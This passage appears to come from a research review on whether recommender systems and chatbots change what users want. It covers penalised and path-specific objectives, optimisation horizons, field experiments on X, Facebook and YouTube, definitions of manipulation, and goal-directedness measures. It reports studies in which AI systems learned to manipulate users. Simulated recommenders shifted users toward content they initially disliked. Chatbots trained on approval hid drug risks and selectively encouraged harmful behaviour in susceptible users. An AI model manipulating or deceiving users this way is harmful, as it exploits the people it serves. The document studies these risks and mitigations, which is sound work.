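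The penalised objective adds up three values for each chosen item: its value under the user's preferences at that moment, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. A recommender that turns people into keen viewers of something they would once have disliked scores well on the first and badly on the other two.

In the simulation, each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and every user started near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so recommenders could get more engagement from them. The table shows average totals when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

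| Value of the chosen items by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, from items to which users would originally have assigned a slightly negative value. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

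Penalised reinforcement learning was trained to raise the sum, so its high sum is unsurprising. A more useful test used recommenders that had trained only on the estimated users. On the "true" simulated users, the penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. On the estimated users, the unpenalised system scored 7.17, more than twice its true score but still well below the penalised system. A company using the method could therefore have chosen the better system while underestimating how bad the other one was.

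Engagement is about 30 per cent lower than with unpenalised reinforcement learning and about 8 per cent lower than with the myopic system, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Those figures come from a simulation built to reward manipulation, so the loss on a real platform might be much smaller. But Kuaishou reports gains of 0.1 per cent as successes, and a platform that judges changes this way would be unlikely to accept a loss anywhere near 8 per cent.

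The definition of safe shifts also has drawbacks. If a good recommendation introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, the method penalises the recommender, because neither the person's initial preferences nor a random feed would have led them to it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for having no recommender, since they can change people too.

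### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to change users. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards a system only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

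In their illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. It still responds to changes in the delicate part, but has no incentive to cause them.

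In the two-visit example, the designer would score the second visit as if the user's taste had not changed. If the unchanged user would give 0.5 on that visit, shifting scores 0.3 + 0.5*w* and matching scores 0.5 + 0.5*w*. Matching scores higher at every value of *w*, so the system can plan far ahead without an incentive to shift the user.

The designer needs to estimate how the user would have developed without the influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted recommender, using a general rule for how tastes change, or holding the initial tastes fixed. They tried all three in the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. Each slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and without slowing the growth of users' loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues considered a fair reward for good service.

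However, none of them stopped the drift. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes more drift even with no incentive to do so. This helps explain why context swapping had failed. Moving recommenders between environments reduced the drift at first by slowing their learning, but eventually increased it by making them more accurate.

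Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because such opinions already withstand influences from many directions. But they also note that if the content that most interests a user is also radicalising, a recommender that only matches interests will radicalise that user.

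Everitt and colleagues earlier proposed learning a model of the user, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of actual clicks. On the causal diagram, this seems to remove the incentive to influence the user, because changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), including Farquhar and Everitt, dispute this in *Discovering Agents*.

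Kenton and colleagues propose that a system influences something in a goal-directed way if it would adapt its policy to a change in how its actions affect that thing. By this test, a recommender that learns its policy from a frozen model of users may still be influencing them in a goal-directed way. Suppose engineers trained the model on past clicks, and the people in those records had become keener on whatever the old recommender showed them. The model would have learned from that influence. If people had reacted differently, the model would have made different predictions, and the recommender would have learned a different policy.

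The same diagram fits a model learned in this way and one obtained by a safer procedure, so we cannot tell from the diagram alone whether the incentive is gone. Kenton and colleagues say this casts doubt on several analyses based on such diagrams, including those of user tampering and path-specific objectives. The results from simulated recommenders are unaffected because they do not depend on the diagrams.

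Kasirzadeh and Evans have a more practical worry, that frozen models go out of date. If a user develops an interest in politics for unrelated reasons, a recommender that relies on the old model will keep showing them very little of it.

### How far ahead the system looks

If long-term rewards create the incentive, keeping recommenders myopic would be a simple remedy, but platforms have been moving toward long-term rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), for example, describes rewards for later engagement that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service.

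*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether shortening the horizon over which a system optimizes removes its incentive to influence users. In one example, a user called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Reinforcement learning on engagement counts each reaction as it occurs, so the best policy over more than two steps is to convert Bob. The paper shows that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence the user. It also shows that a shorter horizon can create incentives of its own, and calls the horizon a useful but imperfect lever.

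Suppose the two-visit example has a third option, content that flatters or alarms the user. This content earns 0.7 on the first visit but changes the user so that the second visit earns only 0.2.

| Weight of the second visit | Match | Slow shift (0.3, then 0.9) | Quick influence (0.7, then 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

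The quick influence scores highest when the weight is below about 0.57, and the slow shift scores highest above that. Honest matching never ranks first, so with these options no choice of horizon would protect the user.

In simulations, chatbots easily learn to influence users quickly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it for this, even when they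 were just 2 per cent of the total, and to treat the rest normally.

The therapist chatbot mostly told users what they wanted to hear, which is different from changing what they want. Its advice on drugs is closer to user tampering, because it changed what users did and then benefited from their better mood. Here too, the simulation allowed this by design, and Williams and colleagues say it would be unrealistic for all users to respond this way. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for the behavior to emerge, since the chatbot learned to identify them.

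*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that systems should have longer horizons because satisfying people's momentary preferences can harm them later. This does not conflict with keeping systems myopic unless the longer horizon applies to engagement. A system that aimed at a user's long-term well-being would have reason to avoid both the flattery and the conspiracy theories, as long as it could not also change how the user judged well-being.

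That condition is difficult to meet. The 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content. The assistant has succeeded by her final preferences but failed by her original ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, including the user's initial preferences, and find flaws in all of them. Some reward influence the user might object to, and others are so cautious that the best policy in many situations is to do nothing.

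## Evidence that real platforms change what users want

Researchers have to run experiments on people to find out whether feeds change real users as well as simulated ones, and different experiments support different claims. A feed can change what people see without changing what they do, or change what they do without changing what they want. If what people want does change, the system may have caused the change because it increases engagement, or only as a side effect.

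| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The feed shows people different things | Records of what appeared in feeds |
| People behave differently | Records of what people watched, clicked or followed, from randomly assigned groups with different feeds |
| People's preferences or attitudes change | Randomly assigned groups and a measure that does not depend on the feed, such as a survey |
| The system changes people because this pays | A comparison of systems that differ only in whether they gain from the change |

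Audits with automated accounts can show what a platform recommends, but not whether the recommendations change users' opinions, because the accounts have none. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), researchers created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks, had most of them watch videos with a particular political leaning, and found that the videos TikTok recommended next leaned Republican.

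The same limit applies to the study in which bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan material than bots that copied real people. Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People* quotes one of the researchers, Homa Hosseinmardi, who attributes the gap to an "intrinsic preference of users" for partisan material. But those users may have acquired the preference from years of earlier recommendations, and the bot experiment cannot show whether they did.

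Platform-wide totals can mislead too. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system can improve its results by driving away people whose behaviour it predicts badly. Suppose 60 users like football and 40 like cooking. If 20 of the cooking fans leave, the share of football fans rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although nobody's taste has changed. Researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time and check who drops out.

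### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a platform's own ranking changes attitudes comes from an experiment on X, which lets people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They ran the experiment without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

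Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76 per cent) used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 (24 per cent) used the chronological one. The study therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and of switching it on in the second.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A positive political score means more conservative answers.

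| Measure | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

No effect of switching off was significant at the 5 per cent level. Affective polarisation is the difference between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

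A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky were 7.4 percentage points more common among those who switched. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

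If switching the algorithm off fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the political score would have fallen by about 0.12. The estimated change was slightly above zero, and because it came from the larger group, it was precise enough to make a full reversal very unlikely.

### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the accounts that people started to follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, while posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared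 in their chronological feeds too.

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that post equally often, and 10 of them are conservative. The user then follows 5 more conservative accounts that the algorithm introduced, so the conservative share of the chronological feed rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. It stays there if the user turns the algorithm off. Someone who has used the algorithm for years probably followed such accounts long ago. If researchers move half of these long-term users to the chronological feed, both halves still follow the accounts it introduced, and the comparison does not measure the algorithm's earlier effects.

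The data support the first part of this account well. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment.

It is less certain that the newly followed accounts changed people's attitudes. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) offers some evidence that they could. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers recommended video creators to 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and paid some of them for correct answers in quizzes about those creators. Payments that led people to follow progressive-minded creators moved their policy views to the left. But people studying for a quiz with a $20 prize probably watch more closely than people who simply follow an account on X.

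Random assignment also did not determine who was using the chronological feed before the experiment. The people who had chosen it were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could make these people respond differently.

The lasting change could be in users' opinions themselves or in the list of accounts they follow, which keeps supplying posts that sustain those opinions. Researchers could test this by switching the algorithm off for all participants and restoring the old list for half of them. If only that half's views then drifted back, the list was maintaining the change.

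The experiment shows that X's ranking changed exposure, behaviour and some political attitudes, but not that the system moved people to the right because conservatives are more engaged. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system that favours popular posts could have favoured conservative activists simply because their posts were popular. Gauthier and colleagues also say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

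### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Before the X study, the best-known experiments had found no political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that the change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content these users saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. In related experiments with Meta, researchers limited reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on polarisation.

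The chronological-feed experiment only switched the algorithm off, and its result agrees with the X study's result for the same change. Meta's algorithm might still have influenced people when they first encountered it, but this is conjecture. An effect on X in 2023 does not show that there was one on Facebook, where the accounts, content and ranking are all different.

Researchers can also test the effect of a particular kind of content by re-ranking the feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each participant's feed that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts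 down for one group and added more of them for another, each with its own control group.

Moving the hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent and made their feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding such posts raised exposure by 23 per cent and made those feelings 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates of the change in feelings have margins of error of about 2 degrees, but they are in the directions the researchers predicted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

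This is good evidence that the order of posts can change attitudes, but it gives little support to the idea that X gains by making its users hostile. Time on X and the number of visits did not change significantly, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder political posts. Rates of liking and reposting rose when users saw more hostile content and fell when they saw less, but the differences were not significant, so a larger study might find a small benefit to the platform.

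Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test on 9,386 people, including a control group. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people assigned to one of five alternative rankings. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources.

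Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. The feeds had no significant effect on support for political violence or on news knowledge. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so they don't necessarily prefer a feed that makes them less hostile.

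Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If X's ranking already maximized time on the site, outsiders should not have been able to increase it. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and X may prioritize phones or something other than time.

### Experiments on YouTube recommendations

Recommendations on YouTube clearly change what people watch, but the evidence that they change opinions is much weaker. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, studied 2,142 frequent users for a month. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from reliable news channels in a hidden tab on some participants' computers, so that YouTube's system would treat these people as keen news viewers.

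The resulting increases in news recommendations and viewing continued after the extension stopped playing the videos. A banner that reminded other participants of the benefits of news had no observable effect. Recommendations also influenced later viewing more strongly than viewing influenced later recommendations. Yet the extra news had no detectable effect on polarisation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their support for democratic norms.

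For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions. Some people got three suggestions that shared the viewpoint of the video they had just watched, while others got two that supported it and two that opposed it. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

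The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that this evidence does not fit popular accounts of YouTube radicalising its users on a mass scale. They also say that sessions of 15 to 30 minutes cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group.

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026) did find an effect on beliefs, though not on a real platform. It compared several ways of choosing and ranking posts in a test with 1,500 people. Participants liked the posts that personalised, engagement-based ranking promoted, but this ranking left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any of the alternatives. This shows that ranking by engagement can distort beliefs without any plan to do so.

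### Why the findings differ

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. On X, switching the algorithm on changed users' views about news events but not their feelings about the parties, which are probably harder to shift. Piccardi and colleagues did shift those feelings, but by removing nearly all of the content most likely to provoke hostility, a far more targeted change than switching between feeds.

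Study size also matters. With two equal groups, researchers need about 17,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, or fewer if they adjust for each person's earlier answers. For an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, they need about 1,100 per group.

This may explain why findings about news appear to conflict. Stray, Baker and colleagues found that adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, whereas Yu and colleagues found no effect. If Yu and colleagues divided their participants equally into three groups, each had about 700 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations but not one of 0.044. Their result counts against a large effect on attitudes but is compatible with a small one.

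The length of exposure probably matters too, but it cannot fully explain the different results, because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within a week and the Meta experiments found none over a longer period. Users' earlier exposure to the algorithm seems more important. An experiment on people who have used an algorithm for years measures the effect of a further change and misses earlier changes that do not reverse.

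Together, the experiments make it likely that some feeds slightly change some political attitudes. They do not show that all feeds do so, or that the changes go in one direction. Most of the experiments concern political opinions, so they provide much less evidence about whether people who see a lot of football or celebrity gossip come to want more of it.

### Wanting and not being able to stop

A person can use an app more without wanting to. A recommender that learns from clicks records that somebody clicked but not why, and Burr and colleagues argue that it may be learning what users cannot resist instead of what they want.

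In data from the campaign group Time Well Spent and the app Moment, people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day, and 64 per cent regretted their use of it. Separately, researchers trained a model to predict which of two headlines BBC readers would click more. When the model scored articles from 33 news outlets, it rated those in the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* as more appealing to BBC readers than the BBC's own articles.

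Both examples show that what people click on and how long they spend can differ from what they would choose on reflection, but neither shows compulsion. People who track their phone use are probably more worried about it than most, and someone can regret an hour on Facebook even if they could have stopped. BBC readers may click on a lurid headline and still have good reasons to prefer the BBC as a source of news.

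Burr and colleagues suggest that feeds may create compulsive habits as well as exploit existing weaknesses. Refreshing a feed sometimes brings something rewarding and sometimes nothing, much like playing a gambling machine. If users return more often, the system gets more evidence about what rewards them, which creates a positive feedback loop. In 2018, however, Burr and colleagues considered the evidence insufficient to settle whether such systems cause addiction. One study that found signs of addiction had surveyed only college students, using criteria adapted from those for substance dependence.

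A platform's records would look the same whether it exploited a user's weakness or changed the user's preference. Suppose somebody wants to spend 30 minutes a day on an app but spends 60, and a new ranking raises their use to 80. If they still want 30, the excess has grown from 30 minutes to 50, which suggests that the feed has become harder to resist. If they now want 50, the excess is still 30 minutes and their preference has shifted. To distinguish the two, researchers have to ask people, both before and after the change, how much they want to use the app. Luo and colleagues found that night use rose after the sleep reminders, but either explanation could apply because usage records do not show whether people wanted to be awake.

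### When influence counts as manipulation

Changing somebody's mind is not always manipulation, since a good teacher does it too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, analyse the idea along four lines:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will affect some objective. This requires no claim about consciousness.
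- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence.

A strict definition requires all four conditions. Without the intent requirement, it would include a system that harms someone by accident while trying out random recommendations. Without the harm requirement, it would include software that influences students by design, ordering their mathematics exercises so that they learn faster.

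Covertness is the most disputed of the four. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against tying the two closely together. Compulsive use shows why, since someone may know that a feed is designed to keep them watching and still stay up until three. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would say that a person who is aware of an influence but does not assent to it is being coerced. But this person could close the app at any time, so neither "manipulation" nor "coercion" fits very well.

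The shift in attitudes on X meets at most some of these conditions. It may have been covert, because users know that an algorithm chooses their posts but cannot easily see that it shows fewer from news organisations. People disagree about whether a shift towards more conservative views is harmful, and the experiment found no significant effect on well-being. The system would have an incentive to cause the shift if users with more conservative views were more engaged, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also provided no evidence of intent, because a system that only predicts likes and replies could have produced the same feed.

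The re-ranking experiments show that influence can be covert without being manipulative. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, although the extension re-ranking their feeds was changing how they felt about the other party. But they had agreed to take part in research, and the researchers gained nothing from making them friendlier or more hostile.

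Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that companies have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their systems had learned to promote such material because it attracted engagement. This is some evidence that recommenders can learn to exploit people's reactions within a single recommendation. It does not show that they change preferences to increase later engagement, because a misleading headline can get a click without changing what the reader wants.

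### Separating a means from a side effect

A direct test would compare two versions of a platform's recommender, one trained to maximise engagement over a short period, such as the current visit, and the other trained to maximise it over months. Everything else, including the data, the videos and the measure of engagement, would be the same. The company would randomly assign users to the two versions and measure their preferences independently of the feed, for example by occasionally asking everyone to choose from the same set of videos.

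If the long-horizon version changed preferences more, this would be suggestive but not conclusive. That version might just be better at finding what people like, and people may grow fonder of whatever they see often. To help rule out this explanation, a third version would also plan over months, but with a path-specific objective that gives it no credit for changing users' tastes.

Suppose users initially pick a horror film 20 per cent of the time in the independent test. The table shows how often they might pick one after six months of using each version.

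| Version | If changing users is a means | If it is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 22% | 22% |
| Long horizon | 30% | 30% |
| Long horizon, no credit for changed tastes | 23% | 30% |

The two columns differ only in the bottom row. In the first column, most of the extra change disappears when the system no longer benefits from it. In the second, the change remains, so the benefit was not the cause. A company could also check whether the long-horizon version recommends horror films early on to people who do not yet like them, losing engagement at first and recovering it later. The simulated recommender that tampered with its users' politics followed this pattern.

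A small difference between the test's first two versions would not rule out manipulation by either, because a short-horizon system can also benefit from influence that works quickly. Staff would have to stop choosing between variants during the test, because choosing by engagement can itself favour versions that change users. Errors in estimating how people would behave with unchanged tastes could also distort the third version's results.

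None of the experiments on X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit or YouTube described above makes this comparison. They changed the order of posts, the recommendations or the choice of feed, but not how far ahead the platform's system planned. Kuaishou did compare a system trained to bring users back sooner with its older method, but it reported how often people used the app, not what they wanted.

Large platforms could run the test fairly easily, since some already assign tens of millions of users to experiments and can survey a small fraction of them. Outsiders cannot run it because they do not control the recommender's training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that companies have little reason to allow or publish such research, since evidence of manipulation would damage their reputation. A company may therefore have unpublished results.

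## Which goal, and which system has it

If a company ran that test and found that its recommender changed users' tastes because doing so served a goal, the company would still not know which goal. A feed full of videos that users go on to watch fits the goal of raising watch time, but it may fit just as well with raising revenue, predicting users accurately or making them easier to predict. Which goal it is also depends on whether "the system" means the ranking software alone or includes the people who keep adjusting it.

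### Four goals for one feed

Burr and colleagues point out that people can describe a recommender's goal either as maximising relevance to the user or as maximising the rate of clicks, and that technical papers often treat the two as the same. But they can differ. For example, a user who leaves a search engine quickly has often found what they wanted.

Suppose a video service can put one of four videos at the top of a user's page. Three are free and earn half a penny in advertising revenue for each minute watched, and the fourth is a film that costs £3 to rent. The error is the average squared error of a forecast that gives the correct chance of a click for each video.

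| Video | Chance of a click | Expected minutes | Expected revenue | Error of the forecast | Choices the software will predict correctly next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free documentary | 50% | 10 | 5p | 0.25 | 70% |
| Film to rent | 10% | 3 | 30p | 0.09 | 70% |
| Free lecture in a language the user does not know | 1% | 0.05 | Almost nothing | 0.01 | 70% |
| First episode of a free serial | 40% | 6 | 3p | 0.24 | 85% |

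A system pursuing watch time picks the documentary, and one pursuing revenue picks the film. Burr and colleagues mention the same conflict between free and paid videos. A system that chose videos to keep its forecasts accurate would pick the lecture, because it can predict with near certainty that the user will ignore it. A system that tries to make users easier to predict picks the serial, since people who start one tend to come back for the next episode.

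Most menus of videos provide less evidence about which goal a system is pursuing. If every video were free and carried the same advertisements, ranking by minutes watched and ranking by revenue would give the same order, so no number of observations would distinguish the two goals. Accuracy is easier to rule out. A system that chose videos to make its predictions accurate could fill the feed with ones it knew users would ignore. Platforms don't do this, so accuracy evidently doesn't govern the choice of videos, even though it governs the training of the model. Recommending the serial is consistent with trying to make users more predictable, but a system maximizing long-term watch time might also recommend it because users would return for later episodes. To separate these two goals, an experimenter would need content that makes users more predictable but reduces their later viewing, for example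 by getting them into the habit of closing the app after ten minutes.

Even with good menus, an observer can't identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that people can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had a goal. They could say, for example, that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have also long known that a goal that assigns zero value to every outcome fits any record, because it makes no choice better than any other. To prefer one goal to another, an observer has to intervene or adopt some further principle.

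### Scoring a goal by its predictions

One such principle comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The calculation has five steps:

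1. Choose the decisions to study, such as which of two videos to show, and an outcome that they affect, such as how long the user watches.
2. Give each outcome a value. These values are the hypothesis about the system's goal.
3. Work out how a system with that goal would choose at each level of skill. At each level, assume that its choices are otherwise as random as possible, so that the predictions rest on nothing but the goal. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.)
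4. Find the level of skill that best predicts what the system really did, and average the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the system's choices.
5. Subtract the average for an observer who gives every option the same probability.

For a single choice, the predicted probability of an option is proportional to exp(*β* × value), where *β* is the level of skill. At *β* = 0 every option is equally likely, and as *β* grows the best option becomes almost certain.

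MacDermott and colleagues work an example in which a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is the same for a recommender that has two videos to choose from and picks the one the user would watch longer 80 per cent of the time. Let that video have a value of +1 and the other −1. The best prediction has *β* = ln 2, which gives the longer-watched video a probability of exactly 0.8. Its average logarithm is

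0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

An observer who tossed a coin would get ln 0.5 = −0.69. The recommender's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A recommender that always picked the longer-watched video would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

| How often it picks the longer-watched video | Score for the goal of watch time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
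| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

Even a score of 0.19 can add up to strong evidence over many choices, because it applies to each one. If the recommender picks the longer-watched video in 80 of 100 pairs, that record is more than 200 million times as likely under the best prediction as under coin-tossing.

That is overwhelming evidence against random choice, but not against other goals. Suppose the longer-watched video also earns more money in 80 of the 100 pairs, and less in the other 20. A recommender that always picked the more profitable video would pick the longer-watched one 80 times. It would score 0.19 for watch time and 0.69 for revenue. An analyst who calculated only the watch-time score would have found a real pattern but named the wrong goal. If the record contained only the 80 pairs in which the longer-watched video earns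 more, both goals would score 0.69.

The method can also search for a goal that nobody has guessed. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that people suspect of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. The analyst chooses the outcome, such as users' tastes in six months, and the software looks for the values that best predict the system's choices. The search may miss the best values, so the resulting score is a lower bound. A goal that assigns zero value to everything is consistent with every record, but it scores zero because it predicts only random choice.

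A system could score high for users' tastes even if it influenced them only as a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. So if recommendations affected next month's viewing only by changing users' tastes, a system pursuing next month's viewing would score at least as high for tastes as for viewing.

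### Combining the score with a disturbance

The feedback criteria require an error, and a maximiser has one only if an observer treats a slope of zero as its goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness needs neither a reference value nor an error. It also compares rival goals on one scale and measures degrees of goal-directedness, whereas the 1943 definition only classifies a system as goal-directed or not.

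The measure does not require the system to correct anything, however. A frozen ranking model could get the maximum score for watch time for as long as its old choices happened to suit its users. Recalculating the score after a disturbance can fail to reveal this, because the standard measure gives the same score for reliably missing a goal as for reliably reaching it. Suppose that tastes reverse, so that in every pair the video users used to watch less is now the one they watch longer. Once it had caught up, a recommender that adapts would again pick the longer-watched video 80 per cent of the time and score 0.19. A frozen one would pick it 20 per cent of the time and also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance. With that version, recalculating would distinguish the two, because the frozen model would score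 −0.19.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because a system may have a goal and be bad at reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to reach a goal square on a grid. They chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, although the task was the same. A recommender would likewise score low on new users if it had little information about them. An analyst could check whether this explains a low score by scoring the recommender separately on users with long histories.

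To calculate such scores for a real feed, outsiders would need more than a list of what users saw. For a sample of requests, the platform would have to release:

- the candidates the software chose from, including those it did not show
- the information about the user that the software had at the time
- the choice it made, or preferably the probability of each choice
- the minutes, revenue and other outcomes from a small share of requests in which it chose at random

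The random choices matter because without them nobody knows how long a user would have watched a video the software passed over. Even random choices would not be enough for goals that take months. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure cannot be computed from observational data alone, because the analyst has to be able to run different policies and see what happens. A platform could do this on its own users, but outsiders would need its cooperation or a very good simulation. MacDermott and colleagues have tried the method only on a small simulated grid.

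### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no measure of this kind is objective, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their objections is that the same behavior can fit goals described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, to eat it now or keep it for later, or to stop being hungry. Similarly, a feed might be pursuing minutes watched, minutes watched on phones, or minutes watched before midnight.

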